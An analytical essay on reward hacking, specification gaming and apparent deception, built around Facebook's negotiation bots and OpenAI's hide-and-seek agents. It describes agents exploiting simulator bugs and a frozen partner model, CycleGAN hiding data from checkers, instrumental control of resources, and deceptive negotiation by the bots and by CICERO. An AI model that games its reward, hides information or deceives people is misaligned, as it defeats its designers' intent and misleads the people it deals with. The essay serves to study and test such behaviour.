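Batra and Lewis said the bots drifted from English because they got no reward for writing it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, accept that explanation and think it applies well beyond this project. In their view, training produces whatever behavior scores well, whether the designers meant to allow it or never thought of it.

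Baker and colleagues took much the same view of some of their own results. Near the end of their paper they call surfing and similar tricks "unwanted behaviors" and cite two earlier works on the problem. The later one, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs by mutation and selection. It likens many of the results to tales in which a genie grants a wish literally. Some of the stories involve a misspecified fitness function, a score that rewards something other than what the experimenter thinks it rewards. Others involve "unintended debugging", in which the evolved programs exploit a fault nobody knew about. Some surprises were welcome, such as solutions that beat the experimenter's expectations or resembled something in nature. The organisers picked the stories from 90 submissions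 as "greatest hits", so the collection is evidence that such surprises happen in many laboratories, but not of how often.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. One kind is reward hacking, in which the designer's objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might cover up the mess. Another is negative side effects, which arise when an objective covers one task and leaves out everything else. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything in a building that a robot might damage.

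### Gaming, misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call this "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) sets two conditions: the developers or users did not intend the action, and the action scores highly. The second condition excludes incompetence, such as a bot that bargains badly and scores badly. The term now also covers large language models. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating.

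Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. For example, a robot might be rewarded for putting toys in their proper place in a home where every toy belongs on a blue shelf. In a second home, where the toys belong in a chest, it may skilfully carry them all to a blue shelf, and its reward would fall. A robot that games its specification by pushing toys under the table would keep earning a high reward, even though its designer would be unhappy with the result. Continuing to measure the reward in the new setting therefore helps to tell the two problems apart.

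A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that has learned to carry out a search. It represents an outcome, predicts where various actions would lead and selects the action that leads closest to that outcome. A tidying robot's policy might work this way, or it might be only a large set of learned responses, such as gripping any toy that comes into reach, which would not make it a mesa-optimiser. The outcome a mesa-optimiser searches for need not match the reward used to train it. Facebook's rollouts were a similar search, but they are not an example of mesa-optimisation because the researchers wrote the search themselves and gave it the game's points to maximise.

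### English as a side effect

Facebook's team wanted good deals in readable English, but in the discarded runs the reward covered only the deals. This resembles the broken vase, which was a side effect, more than the covered-up mess, which was a way of gaming the reward. The odd text would count as gaming only if it was a way of scoring well, and Facebook published no scores for those runs. If the bots could have scored as well in English, they lost it as a by-product of learning to bargain. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption to anything its objective ignores for "even a tiny advantage", and the bots would have had such an advantage if they handled another wording very slightly better than English.

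One of their suggested remedies is an impact regulariser, a penalty for changing the environment more than necessary. It is hard to choose what to measure the change against. A robot penalised for any departure from the room's starting state would also try to stop other people from moving the furniture. They therefore suggest comparing the agent's effects with those of a baseline policy that is known to be safe. Facebook's supervised updates worked on a similar principle, pulling the bot back towards the way people wrote without needing a list of grammatical errors. They also had a similar weakness. People in the recorded dialogues made concessions, so the updates also pulled the bot towards conceding, which the researchers were trying to train away.

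Victoria Krakovna, the lead author of the DeepMind article, maintains the main catalogue of specification gaming. Her introduction to it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A public copy of the catalogue, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has about 60 entries, but none for Facebook's bots. The entries aren't limited to games and robots, since one is for a text generator that wrote obscenities after a bug reversed its reward. Perhaps nobody submitted Facebook's bots, as the catalogue grows partly through submissions. But leaving them out fits the definition, because no one has shown that the drift was a way to win points.

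### Hide-and-seek, one exploit at a time

*Specification Gaming Examples* has one entry for hide-and-seek. It groups surfing, endless running and the two ramp tricks as ways to "exploit the physics simulator", though that description fits some of the four better than others.

A gap in the simulated physics explains endless running least well, because a hider that runs across an endless floor behind a portable wall violates no law of physics. The gap was in the rules, since early versions had neither a boundary nor a penalty for leaving. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classes this as reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues distinguish reward hacking caused by a flawed reward, which designers fix by changing what they reward, from reward hacking caused by a loose environment, which they fix by changing the simulated world. OpenAI's team did both. Either fix might have been enough,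 since solid walls would have kept the hiders in and a large enough penalty would have made leaving score worse than staying. The reward and the arena together made running away the best strategy, so the fault cannot be assigned to either alone.

Hiders that ran away were also hiding very well. Running away was unwanted because it ended the contest that the reward was meant to drive, so a hider could earn a perfect score and still ruin the experiment.

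Ramp removal is the clearest simulator error, and an example of what Lehman and colleagues call unintended debugging. Baker and colleagues could have discouraged it through the reward. In a simpler arena with one fixed room, which they used for illustration, agents lost points for taking an object outside. Under the published rules of the main arena, agents lose points only for going outside themselves. Krakovna and colleagues argue that in such cases the false assumption behind the task matters more than the bug. A designer who assumes that walls hold is like one who builds a traffic system assuming that the road network's software has no security holes.

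Surfing is harder to judge. The reward was right, because seekers earned points for seeing hiders and the surfers did see them. The gap was in the movement rule, which let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. Rudner and Toner list surfing among cases of robots exploiting simulation bugs to move in physically impossible ways. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human might try, without exploits of the physics engine. Baker and colleagues' wording supports this account, since surfing is their first example of "unwanted behaviors."

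But the same paper that treats surfing as a defect also presents it as the fifth of six stages of emerging skill, and those stages are its main result. Without surfing and the defence against it, there would have been only four stages. The team enclosed the arena to prevent endless running but left the movement rule that allowed surfing unchanged in the published experiments.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that someone testing a learning algorithm can welcome an exploit, because it shows that the algorithm is good at finding solutions, but someone who wants a particular result in the world can't. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum, from a robot that flips a Lego block over when it should stack it to the Go program AlphaGo's celebrated Move 37, and say there is no objective way to separate the good from the bad. Surfing was a success in a test of whether competition keeps producing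 new strategies, but it would have been a failure for anyone training real robots to search buildings, since a real robot can't move a crate by pushing on itself. OpenAI's project was much closer to the first case, so although the specification certainly had a gap, surfing conflicted only slightly with the designers' intent.

The food-protection game shows what can happen when designers patch the wrong part of a specification. Baker and colleagues penalised hiders for going too near the walls after the preparation phase, to keep them around the food. The hiders still learned to trap the seekers in a corner, after about 70 billion samples of play. Without the penalty, they learned to do this in half as many samples, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders kept to the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into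 the corner, which took about 140 billion samples to learn. The penalty changed the hiders' method and how long they took to learn it, but it only restricted where they could stand, and the trap depended on moving the seekers.

### Tactics that worked on the simulated partner

The Facebook paper contains a better example of specification gaming than the drift, though it received far less attention. In this example, the bots wrote ordinary English. After training for points, they tended to repeat the same demand turn after turn. Lewis and colleagues found that this tactic worked better against the imitation bot than against people. In a conversation from Lewis's slides, the bot writes "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person asks for two balls and the book, then asks whether the bot is reading the messages, and refuses the deal.

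The bots also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the bots picked this up from the human dialogues, where people usually wrote "I agree" near the end and their partners rarely went on bargaining afterwards. The people stopped bargaining because they had agreed, but a model that learns only which messages tend to follow which can use the words as if they made the other side stop.

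The simulated partner had learned from the same dialogues, so the trick could work on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bot asks for items worth 8 points and the simulated partner accepts half the time. The bot then averages 4 points. If opening with "I agree" raises the acceptance rate to 70 per cent, the average rises to 5.6, and training will favour the phrase. If the same opening annoys people and only 40 per cent of them accept, the bot averages 3.2 points with them. But no person takes part in this stage of training, so that lower score doesn't affect the bot's parameters, and the bot can learn a tactic that works on the simulated partner but backfires with the people that partner represents.

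The published results fit this account. Adding reinforcement learning and rollouts raised the bot's rate of deals with the simulated partner but lowered it with people, from 76.5 to 57.2 per cent. Conversations with people also grew longer, from an average of 5.3 turns to 7.2. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated partner did not reproduce well how readily people walked away. Its training data probably included few negotiators as stubborn as the trained bot, so it had few examples of how people respond to one.

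Rollouts seem to have made the problem worse, because the bot then relied on a model of human replies both in training and when planning each message. In negotiations with people, reinforcement learning alone lowered the rate of deals by 9.2 percentage points and rollouts alone lowered it by 4.4. Together they lowered it by 19.3, more than the sum of the two. Lewis and colleagues don't report how many conversations these percentages are based on, so the size of the extra loss is uncertain.

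Dharna and colleagues describe a close parallel from 2018. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting. Such a policy does well in the imitation but fails in the real game, because it leads to situations that the imitation predicts wrongly. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent also had access to the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find, whereas Facebook's bot received only its partner's messages. Krakovna's catalogue includes the Doom agent, and by that standard the repeated demands have a better case for inclusion than the famous garbled text.

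The designers wanted bots that could bargain with people, but the specification rewarded the bots for scoring points against a model of people. Against humans, the bots pursued the same points with tactics that no longer worked as well. Amodei and colleagues would call that a failure under distributional shift, meaning trouble that arises when conditions in use differ from those in training. It was not goal misgeneralisation, as nothing suggests that the bots' goal changed. Whether it was a failure still depends partly on what Facebook wanted. The combined bot outscored its human opponents, so a designer who cared only about beating the other side might have been content.

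### What a second learner adds

Because the simulated negotiator was fixed, it gave in to repeated demands as readily at the end of training as at the start. A partner that was also learning would have lost points each time it gave in and would probably have learned to hold out. Facebook's decision to freeze one bot therefore preserved the bots' English, but it also let the other bot use bad tactics without penalty.

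In hide-and-seek, the hiders partly closed a gap in the specification by learning to lock the boxes before the seekers could surf on them. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do this, and the hiders' average reward kept falling after they had discovered the defence. They learned to prevent surfing because it lowered their reward, not because it was physically odd. An opponent's learning will therefore correct a gap only if the gap lowers the opponent's reward, and neither of Facebook's bots lost any reward when the other stopped writing English.

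The two games also differ in how far the players' interests conflict. Because one team's gain in hide-and-seek is always the other's loss, hiders and seekers have no reason to develop a shared code. Negotiators compete over the items, but both get nothing unless their final entries match, so both benefit from any signal that helps them agree.

Learning programs with a common interest can together defeat the purpose of a task. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment called PAIRED, in which one program made a simulated robot easier or harder to control while two others learned to control it. The first program and one of the controllers both scored more when that controller outperformed its rival. The first program appeared to make the robot harder to control for the rival and easier for the other controller, so the difference in their scores no longer measured skill. The researchers never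 fully established how it told the two controllers apart.

A reward for English might not have been enough to keep two learning bots intelligible. CycleGAN, another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, used networks trained together to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Other networks checked that the maps looked like maps. The system produced convincing maps and still recovered the photographs by hiding details of each photograph in its map, in a pattern too faint for people to see. Similarly, a reward for fluent text would have discouraged "to me to me to me", but two bots could still have learned to use "I'd like the hats" as a request for the balls. The fixed partner guarded against this better than a grammar score would have, because it kept responding to the word "hats" roughly as people do.

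### Securing boxes as an instrumental goal

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people seek money for many purposes. Some safety researchers worry that capable AI systems might seek control over resources whatever their designers had asked for, because such control would help with nearly any goal. Joe Carlsmith, in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses hide-and-seek as an early and rudimentary example. The agents learned strategies that depended on controlling boxes and ramps, although they received no reward for touching either.

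Baker and colleagues' variants of the game provide some support for this argument. In one, the hiders could also earn points by eating food in the middle of the arena, but only while all of them were out of sight. They locked the ramps at the edge and built their fort around the food. In the food-protection game, where sight did not matter, they took control of boxes and of the seekers. The hiders thus used similar means under three different rewards, as the argument predicts. In the main game, they also locked objects they had no use for, since the seekers might use them.

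In other variants the agents secured much less. When the researchers removed the walls and put only one player on each team, the hider used a box as a moving shield and never progressed to building locked forts. In another version, the food reappeared in a new place each time a hider ate it. When the food stayed within a square one-sixth or one-fifth as wide as the arena, the hiders built a fort around every place it could appear. When the square was a quarter as wide, the food was too much trouble to hold, so they ignored it and built a small fort for themselves.

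Amodei and colleagues discuss a measure called empowerment that makes the limits of the example clearer. An agent has high empowerment when it can reliably bring about many different situations. An agent locked in a small room has little, but would have more if it had a key. The hiders usually shut themselves in a small room. They controlled a good deal of the arena during the preparation phase, but they used that control to reduce the seekers' options, and by the end the hiders had few options themselves. This is closer to denying resources to a rival than to accumulating them.

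The setting also favoured tool use. OpenAI's team supplied objects that agents could move and lock, and an opponent that could exploit any object left loose. Agents trained without opponents to seek unfamiliar situations moved boxes around but did not secure them in any purposeful way. This counts somewhat against the claim that almost any goal leads to control over resources, though a defender could answer that the claim concerns far more capable agents. Hide-and-seek does support the narrower claim that agents can learn to secure objects that are not part of their reward, if rivals could otherwise use them.

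### How to test for a goal inside the agent

Neither experiment tested for mesa-optimisation. Facebook's researchers measured scores, deals and language. OpenAI's researchers used five extra tasks to measure whether the agents' earlier training helped with new ones. A hider that locks a ramp may be searching for ways to keep the seekers out, or it may have learned to lock any ramp it comes across. The two look the same in an ordinary game, so locking ramps there doesn't show that the hiders had a goal of controlling them.

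Neither experiment properly tested for goal misgeneralisation. Baker and colleagues did place trained agents in slightly larger games without further training, with up to six hiders instead of the three or fewer they had trained with, or up to four ramps instead of two. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, which shows that their skills carried over somewhat, but locking ramps still helped them stay hidden in every version. A better test would make locking objects conflict with staying hidden, for example in an arena where the only cover is a single box that a hider must keep moving as the seekers walk around it. If a hider promptly locked the box and stood in full view, that would suggest it had learned to lock things for the sake of locking them. The researchers would still have to rule out that it lacked the skill to move with the box.

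A test for mesa-optimisation could begin with a technique the team had already used. For the object-counting task, they froze the agent's parameters and trained a small classifier to read the number of hidden boxes from its memory. A similar classifier could try to predict from a seeker's memory where it will take a box some 50 steps later. If it did much better than one given only the seeker's observations, the memory would contain something like a plan. The researchers could then alter that part of the memory during a game and see whether the seeker headed for the new destination and found a route around any obstacles.

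The researchers could next block the seeker's usual method and offer another. For example, they could wall off both ramps and place a low, easily climbed platform, new to the seeker, beside the fort. A seeker that searches for ways to see the hiders might use the platform in its first game. One that relies on learned responses would be more likely to keep pushing boxes towards the ramps. To find out what the seeker is searching for, the researchers could let it choose between two equally high places, one overlooking the hiders and the other overlooking an empty fort.

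Both steps would need controls. Running the test on an agent with a hand-written planner, such as Facebook's rollouts, would show whether the test can detect search at all. Paired conditions would also help. To measure gaming by a customer-service model, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares how often the model withholds a rating link from hostile and friendly customers, so that cases where it simply forgets the link cancel out. A similar test could compare how often the seeker climbs when hiders are on the far side of the platform and when nobody is there. If it climbed equally often in both cases, climbing would be a habit rather than a means of finding hiders.

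For now, the fact that the seekers were slow to start surfing is weak evidence that the agents did not do much search internally. If they could work out what would happen when they gripped a box while standing on it, they might have tried surfing soon after the hiders began locking the ramps. They needed about 270 million more games, which suggests that the training procedure did most of the searching.

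## Whether the bots had a language and whether they deceived

Facebook's team claimed that the bots in its discarded runs had developed their own language and that its published bots had learnt to deceive. The public evidence for each claim is a few lines of conversation. OpenAI made neither claim about its hiders and seekers.

### Three ways to read the transcript

The famous exchange about balls isn't in the paper, which contains no drifted text. The fullest version is in the Atlantic article that Nextgov reprinted, with six messages each from Bob and Alice. Lewis showed the first seven of these twelve messages in his slides. Neither version gives the pool of objects, the bots' values or the division they entered at the end, so readers can't tell what either bot stood to gain or whether the conversation led to a deal. Alice's second and third messages are identical in The Atlantic, but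 in the slides the third breaks off at "to", perhaps because Lewis trimmed it to fit.

Batra thought repetition could be a way of counting. SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted him explaining that if he says "the" five times, a listener might understand that he wants five copies of an item. He was illustrating how agents can invent codewords, not translating Bob and Alice. Kahn later went further and interpreted Bob's "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

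The bots' messages reminded Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, of what Google Translate produces when people feed it nonsense. His Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) linked to a series of examples, including "The sphere of the sphere is the sphere of the sphere". A network that writes one word at a time can get stuck in this kind of loop without the repetition meaning anything. After "to me", its running summary of the conversation may be much the same as it was after the previous "to me", so it gives "to" a high probability again.

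If the discarded runs used the published sampling method, which squares the odds between words, loops would have lasted longer. In Alice's first message, "to" follows "me" eight times in a row. Suppose the odds are three to one that "to" follows "me" rather than the message ending there. The chance of eight in a row is then about 10 per cent. Squaring the odds to nine to one raises it to about 43 per cent.

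Ryan Lowe, the OpenAI intern who told The Register that such codes were nothing to worry about, also called them "very simple and never language-like". He said that the agents' tasks are very limited and that nobody teaches the agents grammar. His view is compatible with Batra's, since a system for counting hats could be useful without grammar. Liberman's comparison is harder to reconcile with Batra's view, because it suggests that the repeated words may have had no use.

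Liberman thought people could reasonably call whatever the bots had a "language", since they already speak of "machine language". He doubted that the text had the words, phrases and sentence structures of a human language, but said there was too little information to tell. He also offered to bet "a substantial sum" that neither the bots nor any direct descendant of their system would exist in ten years.

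### Counting the repetitions

The counting idea can be checked against the transcript. For each of Bob's messages, the table shows how many times "i" appears, the amount Alice mentions in her reply and how many complete "to me"s follow that amount.

| Exchange | Bob's "i"s | Alice's amount | Alice's "to me"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | zero | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | a ball | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | a ball | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | zero | 8 |
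| 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | zero | 8 |

Counting doesn't explain Alice's messages. Eight "to me"s can't stand for eight balls, because a pool in the published game holds only five to seven objects in total. The number of repeats seems to depend on the length of the opening. There are eight after three words ("balls have zero") and seven after four ("balls have a ball"). Four of her messages stop after a stray "to", as if they had reached a length limit. Bob's messages end in rows of full stops, and the longest row follows his shortest message, a single "i".

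The openings of Alice's messages make more sense than the endings. "Balls have zero to me" is close to "balls are worth nothing to me", but each item's value to a bot stays fixed throughout a game, so this doesn't explain why she switches to "a ball" and back. She could instead be stating how many balls she would take, going from none to one and back to none. That would be an odd but possible way to haggle.

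Bob's messages fit the counting idea better. Kahn's translation counts the three "i"s after "can" and ignores the two before it. By the same rule, Bob asks for two objects in his first message, and if we also count the "i"s after "you", he asks for five in his fifth and three in his last. These demands are all possible, but a number isn't enough to identify a deal. With one book, one hat and three balls in the pool, there are four ways to take three objects, and Bob never names an object. People used the phrase "everything else" in the game, so Bob's text may be a fragment of human bargaining without the words that surrounded it.

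Alice's replies don't follow Bob's totals either. She answers one of the two messages containing five "i"s with "a ball" and the other with "0", and her replies to the two messages containing a single "i" differ in the same way. The position of the words might explain the difference. Six replies are too few to establish or rule out a code.

### What a deal would prove

Facebook's spokesperson said that conversations like this sometimes still ended in deals. Even frequent deals wouldn't prove that the bots understood each other, because both see the same pool. If they learned that Bob always takes the hats and Alice takes the rest, their entries would match in every game without either bot using the other's messages.

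The scores would be more informative. A fixed rule of this kind gives the pair about 10 points between them on average, because each player's values are random and add up to 10, and every object Bob doesn't get goes to Alice. To do much better, the bots have to give each object to whoever values it more, which they can do only if their messages carry some information about their private values. Human pairs averaged 12 points, even with failed negotiations counted as zero.

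One report describes how well the drifted bots did. In *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain*, published by New Scientist on the day of Facebook's announcement, Reynolds (2017) wrote that a bot trained only to maximise its score negotiated slightly better than the final bot, but in a nonsensical language. If he is right, this would favour Batra's view over Liberman's. However, Reynolds gave no scores and didn't say whom the bot had played. He also wrote that the final bot did slightly worse than its human opponents, whereas the best published bot did slightly better, so he may have been describing different tests.

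### Invented codes under controlled conditions

In an earlier paper, Batra and several colleagues had reported that two bots developed "grounded language" without human supervision, and The Atlantic quoted this as a sign of what was coming. He and much the same group then examined when such a code resembles human language, in a more careful study also from June 2017. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a guessing game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One bot saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Each question and answer was a single symbol with no meaning at the start.

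The bots learned to answer perfectly about the objects used in training, whatever their vocabulary. When both had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. It had no assigned pairs for objects kept out of training, and the bots got both properties right for only 25.6 per cent of them. With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, they got 38.5 per cent right, but the meaning of an answer still changed from one round to the next.

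A code with reusable parts appeared only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answers to 4 symbols and erased the answering bot's memory between rounds. The same symbol then always meant "blue" in reply to a question about colour, and success on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent. Unlike Facebook's negotiators, the bots in all these experiments shared a single reward and began with no language. But the results show that a perfect score can come from a code with almost none of the structure of a language, which supports Lowe's opinion. Lowe seems to have had the paper in mind when he told The Register that "Natural language does not emerge naturally."

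*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) came closer to Facebook's experiment. It adapted Facebook's game, using peppers, cherries and strawberries as the objects, and trained two agents together from scratch. The agents could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them carries no penalty, they don't bind the sender and they can't be checked. Each agent also proposed a division of the objects, which the other could accept but not see.

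When each agent earned only its own points, most messages consisted of one repeated symbol, whatever objects were in the pool. To find out whether the messages still contained information, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from them. It was right 21 per cent of the time for one agent and 25 per cent for the other, against 20 per cent for a guess made without the messages. The pair obtained 75 per cent of the points jointly available to them when they could communicate, and 77 per cent when they couldn't.

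Agents that shared their points did much better, with 99 per cent of the joint total. The separate network could guess one agent's values 81 per cent of the time, but the other's only 26 per cent of the time. The second agent apparently listened and worked out the best division. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) links the selfish agents' failure to a result in game theory that cheap talk becomes less useful as the players' interests diverge.

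The repeated symbols resemble Alice's "to me to me", and Facebook's bots were selfish too. This is the best experimental support for reading the transcript as noise. But Facebook's bots needed matching entries to score, so they had a stronger reason to tell each other what they were agreeing to. They also started with English words that already influenced a partner's replies, and some of those words might have kept their influence even as the grammar broke down.

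### Changing a message to see whether the deal changes

Lowe later studied how to tell whether agents are communicating or only appear to be, with a team that included Yann Dauphin, who had co-written the negotiation paper. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that researchers often confuse. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what the other agent does. Most of the measures the team reviewed detected only signalling.

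One of these measures, speaker consistency, is

SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

where m is a message, a is the sender's own next action, and the sum runs over every combination of the two. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), the logarithm is zero and so is the total. A higher total means that the message is a better guide to what the sender will do.

Lowe and colleagues had pairs of agents play simple games in which each saw the possible payoffs, exchanged symbols and then chose an action. They measured speaker consistency, which is how strongly an agent's messages are related to its own actions. With two actions to choose from, it reached 0.202, so the agents seemed to be announcing their moves. The researchers then trained other pairs whose messages they replaced with random symbols before delivery. The recipients could learn nothing from these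 symbols, yet speaker consistency was 0.198. Messages and actions were related because each agent's network used the same internal layers to choose both. When the researchers used separate networks, the figure dropped to 0.028.

Facebook's bots used the same parameters for reading and writing, so a similar accident could have affected them. Even if someone found that Bob wrote more "i"s when he was about to claim more objects, the extra letters might reflect the state of his network without conveying anything to Alice.

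Lowe and colleagues measured listening by swapping one message for another, keeping the rest of the game the same, and recording how much the listener's choice of action changed. The choice barely changed in about 89 per cent of the smallest games and almost all of the largest.

The same method would settle the argument about Bob and Alice. A researcher could freeze two drifted bots, replay a conversation with the same pool and values, and change only the number of "i"s in one of Bob's messages, from one to five. The bots choose words partly at random, so the researcher would need to run each version to the end a few hundred times and record both final entries. If the number of "i"s stands for a number of objects, Bob should get about one more object in Alice's entry for each extra "i". If the extra "i"s are padding, the average division should stay the same. Varying the number of "to me"s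 in one of Alice's messages from two to eight would test her messages the same way.

Deleting the messages and seeing whether the bots fail would not be enough. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network can break down on unfamiliar input even if the missing text contained nothing useful. A fair test therefore also needs changes that should mean nothing, such as adding a few more full stops. If those change the deal as much as extra "i"s do, the researcher has shown only that the bots are easily disturbed. The researcher could also look for reusable parts by swapping "balls" for "hats" in a message and checking whether the deal changes for hats in the corresponding way.

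Facebook hasn't released the drifted bots, and a new pair trained with its public code might drift into quite different text. Running the test on a new pair could show whether this kind of training tends to produce working codes, but not what Alice's repeated "to me" did in 2017.

### Two hats and four worthless books

Lewis and colleagues based their claim about deceit on several games, and printed one such game in full. In it, a person and the bot that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts negotiated over how to divide four books, two hats and a ball.

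| Objects | Worth to the bot | Worth to the person | Bot's first demand | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 each | 1 each | Bot | Person |
| 2 hats | 5 each | 2 each | Bot | Bot |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 | Person | Person |
| Points | | | Bot 10, person 2 | Bot 10, person 6 |

The bot opened by offering the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused. The bot then wrote "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the person agreed. The bot would have scored 10 under either offer, so giving up the four books only looked like a large concession. If the bot had asked only for the hats at the start, the person might have accepted at once or might have held out for one of them. With one hat each, the bot would have scored 5 and the person 8.

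Nothing the bot wrote was literally false. Its first message was an offer, which implied an interest in the books without stating one, and it did need the hats. The person rejected that offer, saying the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points to them. They may have been bluffing, misreading the screen or just saying that the ball wasn't enough. We can't tell which from the text, nor can we tell why the bot made its offer.

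The researchers argued that they had found "numerous cases" of this pattern and that nobody had designed it. They also had reason to think the bots weren't simply copying people. The players in the human dialogues were "generally honest", they wrote, so a model that only imitates them should assign a low probability to a deceptive message. Training and planning to score points could still favour such a message if it led to a better deal. They called deceit a complex skill, citing research that children learn it relatively late.

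In his slides, Lewis wrote that the models were "apparently deliberately deceptive". His wording is more cautious than the paper's in saying "apparently" but stronger in saying "deliberately". The slides use a different example, in which the bot seems to ask for a ball and two hats and later settle for the ball and one hat. Only one kind of object had any value to the bot, presumably the ball, so the hat it kept was worth nothing to it. That looks less like a calculated bluff than the game with the books does.

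### Explanations without a plan to deceive

The bots may have learned to feign interest from people. In Facebook's blog post, Lewis and colleagues described it as a tactic "that people use regularly", which seems to conflict with their remark about honest players. If even a modest share of the human dialogues contain the tactic, a bot trained to imitate them could reproduce it, and training for points could then make it more common. The dialogues are public, so anyone could count how many contain it.

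A bot that plans for points could also arrive at the tactic without any idea of what the other side believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bot considers asking for the hats alone. In 60 per cent of its simulated conversations the partner agrees, and the bot gets 10 points. In the rest the partner insists on one hat, and the bot gets 5, so the average is 8. The bot then considers asking for the books as well, though they are worth nothing to it. The partner agrees in 30 per cent of simulations, refuses but accepts once the bot drops the books in 60 per cent, and insists on a hat in the remaining 10 per cent. The bot gets 10 points in the first two cases and 5 in the third. The average is 9.5, so the bot asks for the books.

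This calculation requires predicting what the partner will write next, but not what the partner thinks the bot wants. Facebook's rollouts used only the bot's own values, not the partner's. The bot's network could still have formed an internal estimate of the partner's beliefs, but nobody looked for one. Facebook's blog post refers to chatbots that "build mental models" of the people they talk to, which is a generous description of this procedure.

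Indifference or error could produce the same messages. The reward is 10 whether a bot gets two hats or two hats and four books, so it doesn't discourage the bot from asking for things it can't use. Hagglers often open by demanding nearly everything, and a bot loses nothing by dropping the books after a refusal. The network might also have misestimated the books' value. In the second message, the bot asked for exactly the objects that had value, which is some evidence against a gross error, but the first message may have been a worse guess.

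Given these possibilities, it matters how often the pattern occurred, but Lewis and colleagues did not report a rate. Suppose an indifferent bot includes a worthless object in half of its opening demands and, when the partner objects, drops it half the time. A quarter of the games in which the partner objects would then contain something that looks like a feint. Across several hundred games, that would add up to "numerous cases" without any deceit.

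### The bots as an example of AI deception

Later writers on AI deception have mostly accepted the negotiation bots as an example. Park, Goldstein and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), include them under economic negotiation in a survey of systems that have learned to deceive. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. They leave open whether AI systems have beliefs or goals, because they think the risk depends on whether a system behaves in ways that we would call deceptive in a person. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a paper on safety testing, still cites the bots alongside studies of deception by large language models.

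A definition like this doesn't require showing that the bot had a theory about the person's beliefs, whereas the researchers' own description of deceit does. *AI Deception* (2025), a more recent survey with the same main title, takes a similar approach, and its definition draws on the study of deceptive signals in animals. For example, a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes can mislead a bird without believing anything about birds.

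But Park and colleagues still require a regular pattern and false beliefs in the listener. Facebook did not report how often the bot feigned interest in an item or what people believed about the bot's values. The person who gave up the hats may have thought the bot wanted the books, or may have ignored the opening demand as ordinary haggling. The case for deception is therefore plausible but incomplete under the broad definition, and weak under the paper's own stricter account.

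Park and colleagues have better evidence of deception by CICERO, a later system that Meta, Facebook's parent company, built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to defend England against anyone who moved there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of these messages rules out a change of mind. The game with the books has no comparable record of a plan made before the misleading offer.

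### How to find out whether a feint is deceit

A first step would be to count how often people, imitation bots and reward-trained bots demand a worthless object and then concede it, given the same pools and values. If the imitation bots did so about as often as people, and training for points didn't raise the rate, copying would be the best explanation. A clear rise after that training would suggest that the reward had favoured the tactic.

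The researchers could test whether the bots asked for objects they didn't value as a tactic or out of indifference by retraining them in games where some objects subtract a point from their owner's score. An indifferent bot would then have a reason not to ask for those objects, while a bot that used them as bargaining chips might still ask for them and risk getting them.

The effect on the listener is easier to measure. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) developed a belief misalignment score, which compares what a listener believes after each message with the truth. They note that philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional, but their score doesn't depend on the answer. In their tests, it matched human judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tried. To apply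 the idea to Facebook's game, researchers could ask people to guess the bot's values before and after its opening demand. If the guess for a book rose from 1 point to 2 when the true value was 0, the message would have misled them. A comparison group would receive an opening demand for the hats alone.

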